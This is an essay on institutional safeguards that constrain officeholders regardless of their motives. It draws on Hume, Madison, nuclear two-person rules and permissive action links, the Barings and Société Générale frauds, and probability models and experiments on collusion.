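# Institutional safeguards that limit harm without verifying anyone's motives

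## Designing offices for people who may not be trustworthy

Anyone who gives another person a key, a password, a budget or an army risks its abuse. Two broad ways to reduce that risk are screening and structural safeguards. Screening means judging whether a person is trustworthy, before or during their time in a post, through references, background checks, interviews and the like. A structural safeguard is a rule or physical arrangement that limits what the person can do, whatever their motives. A bank screens a teller when it checks their criminal record. It adds a structural safeguard when it fits the vault with two locks and gives the teller only one key, so that the teller can't open the vault alone, whether honest or not.

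Banks, armies, intelligence agencies and governments all use structural safeguards to limit their officeholders, meaning anyone who holds a post, key, clearance or power that they could abuse. These safeguards are attractive because nobody has to know an officeholder's motives. But people have to run them, and an officeholder may be better at planning than those people are. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, took control of Rome while leaving the offices of the republic in place. Any future technology that raised human intelligence far above its present range would create the same problem.

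Screening and structure usually work together. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan give an example in a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), online as Econlib's *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. A client who must pay a builder in advance first screens builders by asking about their reputations, and hires no one who seems likely to default. The client then has a lawyer write a contract on the assumption that the builder is a rogue. The client may well think this assumption false, but the contract is meant for cases in which the screening failed.

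### Hume's maxim

The classic statement of this attitude in politics is in "Of the Independency of Parliament", an essay from the early 1740s by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, collected in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. Hume reports a maxim of political writers that, when fixing the checks in a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only private interest. If a constitution is not designed this way, citizens must rely on the goodwill of their rulers, which Hume counts as no security at all.

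He then admits that the maxim is false as a description of people, since most men are not knaves. He keeps it anyway because of what happens to fairly honest men when they act in groups.

Hume thinks honour is a strong check on a person acting alone but loses most of its force inside a party, where a man can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps the side and soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli 2005) restates this as a problem of shared losses. Suppose a dishonest act brings a man a gain worth 10 and a loss of reputation worth 100. If he is acting alone, he refrains. In a party of 20 that shares the disgrace equally, his share of the loss is only 5, so he gains by acting dishonestly.

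Hume's other reason is that a senate acts as its majority decides, so if self-interest moves 51 of its 100 members, it acts as it would if all 100 were knaves. He also makes the strong claim that self-interest will always move the majority, but he offers no evidence for it beyond general experience.

Both reasons apply to parties and assemblies, but they give much less ground for suspecting a lone clerk, whose honour is still at stake. Farrant and Paganelli add that reputation restrains people only where others can see who cheated. A clerk whose thefts can't be traced is in much the same position as the party man.

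Hume wanted designers of constitutions to use self-interest as well as guard against it. He judged a constitution by whether its division of power made each body's separate interest agree with the public's. His example was the House of Commons, which controlled the money and so could have stripped the king of his powers one after another. Hume thought it held back because some members wanted offices from the Crown and, together with the honest members, protected the king's powers. His opponents called this influence corruption, but Hume replied that some degree of it was necessary to preserve the mixed constitution.

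### Madison and the dispute over his debt to Hume

According to the introduction to the National Constitution Center's selection from Hume's *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, Alexander Hamilton took the knave maxim directly from Hume's essay, while James Madison, the other main author of the *Federalist* papers, called Hume a "bungling lawgiver".

The most famous American argument for structural safeguards sounds much like Hume's. James Madison made it in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed United States Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he wrote, and if angels governed, government would need no controls. Since men govern men, a constitution has to let the government control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Madison considered voters the main control, but he thought experience had shown the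 need for "auxiliary precautions" as well.

Madison's precautions give each department of government the means and a personal motive to resist the others. An official whose standing depends on the powers of his office will defend those powers when a rival tries to take them. The check therefore does not depend on officials being public-spirited. Madison saw the same policy in private business, where people arrange subordinate offices so that each holder keeps watch on another.

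He made an exception for judges. He put selection first because the work needs special qualifications, and he relied on permanent tenure to end any sense of obligation to whoever appointed them. Judges, like the builder, are screened first and then subject to a structural safeguard.

Scholars dispute how much of this Madison owed to Hume. Zubia (2026), in *Beyond Hume*, accepts that Madison drew on Hume about faction, but argues that the usual picture of a Humean Madison is misleading. In Zubia's account, Madison learned from John Witherspoon, his teacher at Princeton, that reason and conscience can govern the will, and he treated the clash of interests as a secondary device. Zubia's best evidence is that Madison said a constitution should aim first to find the wisest and most virtuous rulers, and then to take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. Madison also mocked the idea of creating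 new parties just to have more checks, comparing it to promoting new vices to counteract the old ones.

Madison's word "auxiliary" fits Zubia's reading. But Zubia's argument concerns what Madison thought good government requires, and it doesn't change how the mechanism in *Federalist 51* works. Zubia himself says that Madison wanted constitutional limits because enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge. The dispute does rule out citing Madison as thinking that structure could replace the search for good people.

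### Planning for the worst case

Hume's reasons were about groups. Brennan and Buchanan's argument also covers single officeholders, and it doesn't assume that most people are bad. They claim that harm rises faster than behaviour worsens, so a designer who plans for the average officeholder will underestimate the average harm.

Their worked example is monopoly. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the price that maximizes profit, while the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. The best single guess at a monopolist's price is halfway between the two. With a straight-line demand curve, however, the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between actual and efficient output. If the profit-maximizer's gap is *d*, the loss is *kd²*, where *k* is a constant. An imaginary average monopolist has a gap of *d*/2 and causes a loss of *kd²*/4. The real population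 causes an average loss of *kd²*/2, because half its members cause the full loss and half cause none. Planning for the average monopolist therefore misses half the harm. To give the right total, a single model monopolist would need a gap about 71 per cent as large as the profit-maximizer's.

Brennan and Buchanan say that harm rises faster than misconduct. They do not show that a few bad officeholders do most of the harm, though that would follow in offices where harm rises very steeply. Where harm grows only in proportion to misconduct, as with small thefts, officeholders' average conduct is a good guide to the harm to expect. It is a bad guide for army commanders, because one who seizes the capital does damage that no number of slightly better than average commanders can make up for. The derivation covers goods with ordinary demand curves, and extending it to liberty or lives takes a further,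 though plausible, step.

If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidders would include the people who intended to exploit it most. Offices that carry power over others can likewise be expected to attract the people who most want such power. This is a presumption offered without data, but if it is right, screening starts with a less trustworthy pool than the general population.

But strict rules also stop good acts. Farrant and Paganelli point out that if a designer assumes officeholders are knaves and they turn out to be angels, the rules have no effect or are somewhat wasteful, whereas a designer who assumes angels and gets knaves faces large losses. They also retell an exchange between Buchanan and Richard Musgrave, an economist with a kinder view of government. When Buchanan asked whether he would not want a muzzle on a pet tiger, Musgrave said no, since he might want the tiger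 to eat the grass.

In *The Constitution of Risk* (2013), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule raises the harder objection that precautions against unlikely abuses can go too far, and can even bring on the danger they were meant to prevent. Turley (2015) is unpersuaded in his review of the book, *A Fox in the Hedges*. He thinks whether a precaution goes too far depends on how heavily one weighs each risk, and that someone who regards a grab for power as a threat to the whole constitutional system will not find Vermeule's flexible approach safer. That seems right, and it means that no one can settle the matter for all offices at once.

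### Four limits and four questions

Most structural safeguards limit an officeholder in one of four respects.

- **What one person can do alone.** A two-person rule, like the one that guards American nuclear weapons, requires at least two authorized people to take part in an act, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Separation of duties divides one transaction among several people, so that the clerk who orders the goods cannot also approve the payment.
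- **What one person can know.** Compartmentalization divides secret knowledge so that each person holds only a part of it.
- **What one person can decide.** Separation of powers divides government among rival branches that can block one another.
- **How long one person can stay.** Rotation of office replaces or moves officeholders on a schedule, however well they perform.

Four questions help in judging any of these designs:

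1. Which act does it block? A safeguard against one abuse may leave the next one wide open.
2. How many people must combine to defeat it? This number is the collusion threshold.
3. Who enforces it?
4. What does it cost, in delay, in good acts prevented and in new risks? Some critics would add the cost of teaching honest people that nobody trusts them.

Writers who plan for the worst case have often neglected enforcement. Farrant and Paganelli quote the economist Gordon Tullock, who objected that something must enforce constitutional rules, "and whatever enforces them is itself unbounded". They point out that Buchanan's favourite comparisons, the muzzle, the fence and the railing at the cliff edge, are all physical objects. Once in place, a fence holds back good and bad dogs alike, but a constitutional rule works only if somebody acts on it, and that person may also be a knave. On their reading,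 Buchanan reintroduces angels to write and enforce the rules, whereas Hume relies on rival knaves at every level.

### A cashier and a safe

A shop owner who has checked a cashier's references and thinks well of him may still keep the shop's takings in a safe with two locks. The cashier has the key to one, and the shift manager knows the combination to the other.

The two locks prevent either the manager or the cashier from opening the safe alone. They don't protect money that never reaches the safe, so a cashier can still steal every day by taking cash for sales and not ringing them up. To stop that, the owner needs a different safeguard, such as having someone else check the stock against the recorded sales.

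Two people must collude to empty the safe (a collusion threshold of two), but only as long as the manager keeps the combination private. If she gets tired of walking over from the stockroom and tells the cashier the number, the safe will look the same, but the cashier will be able to empty it alone.

A steel safe gives some protection overnight without relying on anyone's goodwill. But it opens for anyone who knows the combination. The manager must keep the combination secret, and she gains nothing by doing this well unless the owner holds her answerable for shortages. If he does, he ties her interest to her duty, which is Madison's device on a small scale.

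Suppose each day's opening takes ten minutes of the manager's time at $15 an hour, which costs roughly $900 a year. If the safe holds $3,000 and the owner puts the chance of a lone theft at one in twenty a year, the second lock saves him about $150 a year, less than it costs. If the safe holds $30,000, the lock saves him $1,500 and is worth having. This calculation is right only if harm is proportional to the amount stolen. If losing $3,000 would close the shop, the harm is greater than the sum stolen, and the owner has reason to pay for the lock anyway. He should also count the nights when the manager is ill and the takings sit in the till, where a burglar needs neither key nor combination, since this is the problem Vermeule worries about on a small scale.

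None of these answers depends on whether the cashier is honest, but the collusion threshold does depend on how clever he is. A cashier who reads people well might spend months helping a tired manager until she offers him the number unasked. Hume's maxim covers motives but not ability, though he discusses differences in ability later in the same essay. He thought members of a large assembly are nearly equal in capacity, so checks among assemblies work regularly. The Crown's power belongs to one person, who may have more or less ambition, courage or ability than the last, so the same power can be too great under one monarch and too little under another. Hume could find no fixed amount of royal power that would balance Parliament under every monarch, and he called this an unavoidable disadvantage of limited monarchy.

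## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

One misused nuclear weapon could do so much harm that almost any additional safeguard would be worth its cost, yet in the 1950s the United States sometimes left a weapon in the hands of one person. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that then worked for the Air Force, later recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957. An airman with access to one might have set off a nuclear explosion alone, without orders. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reprints his account.

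### From sole custody to coded locks

In October 1958, Iklé described the danger in a RAND memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. According to the catalogue entry by Wellerstein (2018), a historian of nuclear weapons, Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack. Iklé also recalled recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls. He said General Curtis LeMay heard of the study and ordered every recommendation into effect.

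The two-person part of Iklé's story fits the other evidence. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the rule, then called the "two-man rule", to the late 1950s. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), written by engineers at Sandia Corporation, one of the weapons laboratories, lists it among the procedures already developed. The coded locks came later than Iklé's story suggests, because the same engineers were still arguing for them in October 1961.

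They wanted safeguards beyond the two-man rule. They thought the rule worked against mistakes but were less sure of it against deliberate acts, where a person or a whole group wants the weapon to go off. They worried, for example, that a crew might fire because of bad local intelligence or because it mistook a nearby nuclear accident for an attack. A second person would not prevent this if both drew the same wrong conclusion. The danger had also grown because the armed forces now kept many weapons ready to fire within minutes.

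Engineers responded with a coded switch inside the warhead or bomb that someone could operate from a distance. These locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs. A PAL keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. To open an early version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code, each knowing only part of it. With a PAL in place, the soldiers holding a weapon at a depot could all conspire to use it and still lack the code. They might get around the lock given enough time. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) claims only that such devices delay a deliberate unauthorized act.

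President John F. Kennedy took up the idea because the United States was placing weapons with allied forces in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he and his national security adviser halted these deployments until plans for the locks were under way. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might try to fire one. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 1962), Kennedy approved locks for all weapons in NATO commands or on their way there, including those held by American troops.

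Engineers also applied the two-person rule inside bombers. In a history summarized by the National Security Archive (2022), Sandia safety official William Stevens described a separate cockpit switch that a second crew member had to operate to confirm the intention to release a nuclear bomb. Safety experts had thought the bombs were too easy to arm. In January 1961, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion after a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One bomb went through nearly its whole arming sequence as it fell, but the switch was in the "safe" position.

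### The rule as the Air Force defines it

The Air Force now calls the rule the Two-Person Concept. In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it defines a no-lone zone as an area where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. Each member of the team must:

- hold a current certificate of reliability (the screening programme described below);
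- know the safety requirements of the task and have completed the training;
- have an assignment to that particular task;
- be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

The two-person rule depends most on the requirement that each person know the task well enough to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act. A cook watching a technician rewire a warhead couldn't tell a repair from sabotage.

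A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. Nobody has to prove that the person did anything or intended to. A team member may go alone into a windowless lavatory inside the zone, because nothing in there gives access to the weapon. The Air Force does not let the guard who controls entry to a zone count as the partner of someone inside it, or let two people who hold only interim certificates form a team. It also separates duties by barring the people who store the tamper-evident seals from installing them.

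The Air Force allows exceptions to the two-person rule when the safety rules for a particular weapon authorize them, or when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. An exercise doesn't count as an emergency, but someone might still create a real one, such as a fire, to be alone with a weapon for a few minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) allows commanders to deviate from a safety rule in an emergency, but prohibits them from expending a nuclear weapon until they have an authentic order.

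### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The Minuteman is the American land-based intercontinental missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* sets out how a crew would have launched one from Delta One, a Cold War control centre that is now a museum site:

1. The president gives the order. In the underground control centre an alarm sounds, and the two officers on duty hear a coded message over the speaker.
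2. They check that the message is authentic.
3. They unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel and take out two launch keys, one each.
4. They insert the keys and strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the code character by character, and the deputy verifies and repeats it.
5. They turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
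6. Their key turn counts as one launch vote. The missiles leave only when a second vote arrives, either from another control centre or from an airborne command post.

The crew would have finished in less than five minutes, and the missiles would have needed about half an hour more to reach their targets.

Today's crews work in much the same way, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, which reports from the Wyoming base that operates some of the missiles. Crew members must now turn a key and three switches at the same moment. Someone must also enable the missile with a code, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol before pulling the trigger. The procedure may be in use for a long time. Government auditors said in February 2026 that the Air Force might have to keep the current Minuteman until 2050 because its replacement is late, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside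 the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*.

The second vote stops a rogue crew from launching a missile alone and stops a single crew from blocking a valid order by refusing to launch. A Minuteman squadron has five control centres with two officers each. If any two centres' votes launch a missile (leaving aside the enabling codes), one centre can't launch by itself, and the other four can still launch if one refuses.

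| Arrangement | People needed to launch without an order | People needed to block a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One crew controls the missile | 2 | 1 |
| Two named crews must both vote | 4 | 1 |
| Any two of five crews must vote | 4 | 4 |

Under the last arrangement, an unauthorized launch takes two complete crews, or four people. Blocking a real order means keeping at least four crews from taking part, which also takes four people because one refusal is enough to stop a crew. Adding a second mandatory crew would also have required four people to collude in a rogue launch, but any one of the four officers could have stopped a lawful one.

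### Always and never

Engineers and officers who design nuclear weapons systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Officers in Wiese's article call these two requirements positive control and nuclear surety. The U.S. Air Force describes a "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the United States can use its weapons quickly, but it must be impossible for an individual or a faulty machine to set one off. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* illustrates two errors with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviets build a doomsday machine that fires automatically, so that retaliation is certain, while the Americans delegate so much authority that one unbalanced commander can start a war.

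Every safeguard in this section affects the balance between preventing unauthorized use and keeping weapons ready to fire. The Sandia Corporation engineers who proposed coded locks warned that an enemy might learn to use them to disable a large part of the American arsenal. For years, some of the Navy's shipboard weapons had a removable part that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. According to Stevens, a similar arrangement was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it would have made them slower to use.

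The Sandia engineers also denied that safety always reduces readiness. They argued that a country can keep its force on higher alert if nobody can misuse it. The Minuteman votes do serve both safety and readiness. But when the designers planned for the failure of every crew on the ground, they put readiness first. Wiese reports that if all the missile officers in a complex were compromised, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio.

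### How the rule has failed

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which relayed an Associated Press report, Minuteman crews at Minot in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana broke a security rule twice in 2013 by deliberately leaving the control centre's blast door open while one of the two officers slept. The Air Force lets one officer nap on duty, but both must be awake when the door is open, to keep outsiders out. A sleeping officer can't detect anything, so during a nap the crew depends on the closed door and on the distance between the switches, which stops one person from operating them all. With the door open, an intruder could get in and operate the switches that the waking officer can't reach. In both cases the Air Force punished the commander and the deputy, which suggests that the colleague who should have objected went along. The general in charge blamed discipline, not training,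 and the missiles were reportedly never at risk.

A worse lapse came in 2007, when the Air Force accidentally shipped six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot to a base in Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. A second person adds no protection when everyone assumes that someone else has already checked.

A lock does not restrain people who know its combination. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* reproduces an interviewer's account of a conversation with Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minuteman missile force got its locks. The interviewer told him that Strategic Air Command had installed them but that everyone knew the combination, and McNamara replied that he was shocked and outraged. The story rests on the interviewer's word, and the Air Force has denied a version of it.

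Someone with enough technical knowledge may also be able to bypass a safeguard. Stevens recounts that a safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with metal shields around the launch circuits. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet. Stevens had earlier worried that the military's training manuals were so thorough that they could teach a bad actor how to defeat the weapons' protections, and he recommended shorter manuals for fewer readers.

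### What screening adds

The United States also screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons, under rules set out in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). A commander certifies each person and continues to monitor them. Members agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. A commander can suspend someone immediately without starting a formal removal, for example while the person takes a medicine that might impair performance.

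The two-person rule works as long as one of the two people is honest and alert, and screening makes that more likely. Screening can also pick up slow changes that key switches can't detect, such as heavy drinking or debt. The two-person rule protects against harm in the weeks before anyone notices such changes. The screening programme's manager at the Wyoming base was modest about what it can do, telling Wiese that its members are human and face the same temptations as the rest of society.

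Commanders screen for obedience as well as honesty. The programme excludes people who might launch without an order and people who might hesitate to turn the key when ordered. An officer with doubts about nuclear war may be unsuitable even if entirely trustworthy.

### The person who gives the order

These safeguards all apply to the people who carry out a launch order. In the United States, only the president can give that order, and nobody else has to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, this authority comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Advisers may object but have no formal veto.

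An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Trump Says He's the Most Powerful Man Ever*, describes how a US president orders a nuclear strike. A military aide carries a briefcase with a menu of strike options. The president chooses one and reads codes from a small card to the Pentagon's command centre to prove their identity. Staff then turn the order into an encrypted message that includes the codes to unlock the weapons. Crews could carry out a full launch within 5 to 15 minutes. The missile officers who receive the message can check that it is genuine, but not whether the president was drunk or had misread a radar report. Each officer is there to notice if the other does something wrong, and once they have a genuine order, refusing it counts as doing something wrong.

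The duty to refuse unlawful orders offers some protection. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would push back on an illegal launch order and offer the president alternatives (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). This safeguard depends on one officer being willing to refuse and able to recognize within minutes that the order is illegal. In April 2026, a former CIA officer claimed on a podcast that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had blocked President Donald Trump from using the codes. The White House called the claim false, and no evidence has emerged for it. The chairman has no formal power to block the president's use of the codes.

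The argument for requiring a second person's consent to a president's launch order is the same as the argument for the second key. If the country won't trust a screened and trained officer alone with one missile, it is odd to trust an unscreened politician alone with all of them. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, written during the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) said that Trump shows many of the psychological traits that may lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons, and they called on Congress and senior officials to check him. The general case for a second consent doesn't depend on their reading of this president. Brennan and Buchanan's argument for planning around the worst case applies especially strongly here.

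Defenders of sole authority reply that a crisis leaves no time to get a second person's approval, since an enemy's missiles could arrive in about half an hour. The second person might be dead or out of reach, and an enemy who knew that two people had to agree could prevent retaliation by killing either of them. Deterrence might also suffer if the enemy thought the second person would refuse.

These arguments against requiring a second person's consent are good ones for retaliation, but much weaker for a first strike, which a president can usually discuss for days. They are somewhat stronger when intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch. Some allies also rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first. The choice of second person matters too. A defense secretary is quick to reach, but the president appoints him and can dismiss him. Congress is independent, but it is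 slow and bad at keeping secrets. On balance, the case for requiring a second person's consent seems strong for first strikes and doubtful for retaliation.

The proposed Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, would bar federal money for a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president that a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally had taken place. So even retaliation would require two officials to confirm the attack, though not to approve the response. Sirota thinks the main benefit would be to give commanders a legal ground for refusing an order. That is plausible, but enforcement would still depend on the same officers who would have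 to stand up to the president today. Another bill, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require additional certification before some strikes.

Congress has not changed the law. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the first-use bill in January 2025 with 26 cosponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate. By early 2026 no committee had held a hearing on it, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. Resistbot's August petition, *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, notes that the bill had no Republican cosponsors. At the start of November more than 200 organizations were still asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*.

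Meanwhile, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the department was increasing the president's nuclear options, according to testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). In late November, Markey and fellow senator Jeff Merkley asked for a classified briefing on the administration's nuclear policy review and any plans for new tactical weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

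In one setting, the United States already accepts that two parties must consent to the order itself. American units in Europe keep custody of the nuclear weapons that allied forces would deliver. Under the Department of Defense safety manual, they hand over a weapon only after a valid order has arrived through both the American and NATO channels. This arrangement guards governments against one another. During the Kennedy administration, Italy was already asking for control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its soil.

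Britain has no second consent at the top either, since only the prime minister can authorize the use of its nuclear weapons. It also relies less on locks lower down. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, and by most public accounts a crew needs no code from ashore to fire. Several officers acting together could therefore launch without an order, a risk that Britain accepts so that a submarine cut off from home can still retaliate. To cover that case, each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to every submarine commander, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Two people could sign such instructions in advance, so the American argument that a surprise attack might kill the second person does not by itself rule out a second consent.

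## Collusion and how many people it takes to defeat a rule

Most structural safeguards, like the launch arrangements on a British submarine, fail when enough people agree to defeat them. A designer can choose how many people that takes, but has less control over how easily that many people find one another or how often one of them can fool the rest.

### Separation of duties

Accountants use separation of duties so that it takes at least two people to defeat a rule. One person orders goods, another pays for them, and a third confirms that they arrived. A clerk who did all three jobs could invent a supplier, bill his employer for goods that never existed and pay himself. With the jobs divided, he has to enlist or deceive a colleague.

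Clerks who share a transaction can deceive each other more easily than two launch officers in a missile control centre can. The officers sit in one room and watch each other, while the clerks may see only each other's paperwork, sometimes days later.

Banks divide trading in a similar way. The front office makes the trades, and the back office confirms each one with the other party, settles it and keeps the records. Many banks also have a middle office, which checks the size and earnings of the traders' positions.

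Barings, an old London merchant bank, let one man, Nick Leeson, run both the front and back offices of its futures business in Singapore, so he could bet on Japanese share and bond prices and then record the results as he liked. He hid his losses in an account that he left out of his reports to London. According to The Independent, senior managers thought they were financing a strategy with almost no risk, and the chairman found the profits "pleasantly surprising".

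By late February 1995 Leeson held contracts with a nominal value of £4.66 billion in shares and £14.66 billion in bonds, according to *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings*. He had recovered the year's losses at one point early that month, but in its last two weeks every market he was betting on turned against him, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). He lost more than £800 million, and the bank collapsed. The auditor of the Singapore business had called its controls satisfactory. The government told the House of Commons that this was hard to reconcile with the lack of separate duties there (Hansard, 1995).

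Société Générale, a large French bank, did separate its duties, and it lost far more. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had spent his first years there in the middle office and knew how the checks worked. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, describes his methods. He made enormous unauthorized bets on share indexes and entered 947 fictitious trades that made the bets look hedged. Many of these trades had start dates well in the future, because the back office confirmed such trades only a few days before they took effect. Kerviel cancelled them before anyone contacted the supposed other party, then entered new ones. He varied his techniques to face the same checker less often, and he forged seven emails to support his lies.

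The inspectors found that staff had nearly always carried out the controls as written. But staff did not systematically check more than the procedures required, and no procedure covered cancelled trades. PricewaterhouseCoopers also found that the bank had too few control staff for the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*. Supervision also lapsed after Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007. The bank took two and a half months to replace him, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading account.

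Kerviel was caught by a check that used records he could no longer change. In January 2008 he switched eight fictitious trades to an outside firm, and the bank's systems then showed a huge exposure to that firm. When support staff questioned him, he gave an explanation that one of them later admitted not understanding. He cancelled the trades the next day, and the risk department closed the matter. But the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank needed were working from a copy of the data made before he cancelled, which still showed the exposure. The bank sold off his €49 billion position in three days and lost €4.9 billion, after subtracting his hidden profits from 2007.

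Kerviel may have had help. His trading assistant belonged to the separate operations division and was supposed to be the first check on him, yet the assistant entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion but could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation. A Paris court later tried Kerviel alone and convicted him. If the assistant was innocent, Kerviel single-handedly defeated a safeguard meant to require two people, because he knew what others would check and when.

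### How often two people are both dishonest

Suppose 1 person in 100 would abuse a certain kind of position. If two people hold such positions and their conduct is independent, the chance that both would abuse them is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With a third person, the chance is one in a million. Each added person makes abuse by the whole group 100 times less likely, but only if their conduct remains independent.

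But colleagues face many of the same pressures. Their employer may cut everyone's pay, a gang may threaten the whole office, or a superior may order them all to look away. Suppose a tenth of each person's risk comes from some cause that would corrupt everyone at once. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.009 for each person's private reasons. The chance that both people go bad is

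0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0011,

or about eleven times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third person hardly helps. The chance falls only to about 0.0010, a thousand times the one in a million that independence would give.

A designer can therefore gain more by finding a second checker with a different boss or employer than by adding a third from the same office. The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes, because one cause can mislead several people at once. The Sandia engineers, for example, worried that a whole crew might take a nearby nuclear accident for an attack.

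### Finding an accomplice

These figures describe two people whom an employer has put together. A plotter is already dishonest and can go looking for a partner. Suppose he approaches his colleagues one at a time. Each colleague joins him with probability *q*, reports him with probability *r*, or refuses and keeps quiet, in which case he tries the next. Let *S* be the chance that he finds a partner before anyone reports him. Either the first colleague joins, or the first colleague keeps quiet and the plotter is back where he started:

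*S* = *q* + (1 − *q* − *r*)*S*, so *S* = *q*/(*q* + *r*).

Suppose, for illustration, that each person a plotter approaches has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to join (*q* = 0.01), and each person who refuses has a 30 per cent chance of reporting him (*r* = 0.3). If he keeps asking until someone agrees or reports him, a plot that needs one partner succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If he needs two partners, he has to survive the search twice, so his chance is the square of that, about 0.1 per cent.

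| Chance a colleague joins (*q*) | Chance a colleague reports (*r*) | Plot needing one partner | Plot needing two partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 6% |

Only the ratio of *q* to *r* matters. In the third row, very few staff are corrupt, but very few report an approach either, so the plotter has an even chance. Doubling the share of staff who report an approach protects an employer as much as halving the share who would accept one, and is probably easier.

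The formula assumes that the plotter never runs out of colleagues to ask. A plotter who can approach only the one partner assigned to him succeeds with probability *q*, or 1 per cent in the first row, so letting people choose their own co-signers roughly triples the risk in that case. The formula also treats colleagues as interchangeable, so it understates the risk if the plotter is a good judge of whom to ask.

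A plotter also has to trust whoever joins. The sociologist Diego Gambetta pointed out that the people most willing to join a crime may also be the most likely to cheat their partners. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, tested this on 378 students in Rome. Two students could earn money by reporting the same high die roll, but the second to report could take the whole sum by naming a number one lower. Students who had lied more when working alone were more likely to double-cross a partner. When students could see what everyone in their group of six had last reported, they took part 94 per cent of the time and double-crossed each other least. When they saw only their current partner's last report, they took part 82 to 84 per cent of the time. This suggests that people who have seen each other cheat conspire more successfully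 than strangers do.

### Experiments on pairs

Companies and anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in Munich. One participant could offer a bribe to an official, who could reject it, take it and do nothing, or take it and return a favour. The favour cost the official a little and harmed outsiders by more than the briber and official gained. In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two still disagreed after a minute of online chat, the computer imposed the less corrupt choice.

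Corrupt deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time with single officials. With pairs, they succeeded 47 per cent of the time when each member received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they split it. If the members of a pair had decided independently, each as corruptible as a single official, the rate would have been about 6 per cent. Schikora's explanation for the increase is that pairs were better at seeing that favours would bring more bribes over the ten rounds. Single officials were not necessarily more honest, since a deal also failed when an official kept the bribe and did nothing.

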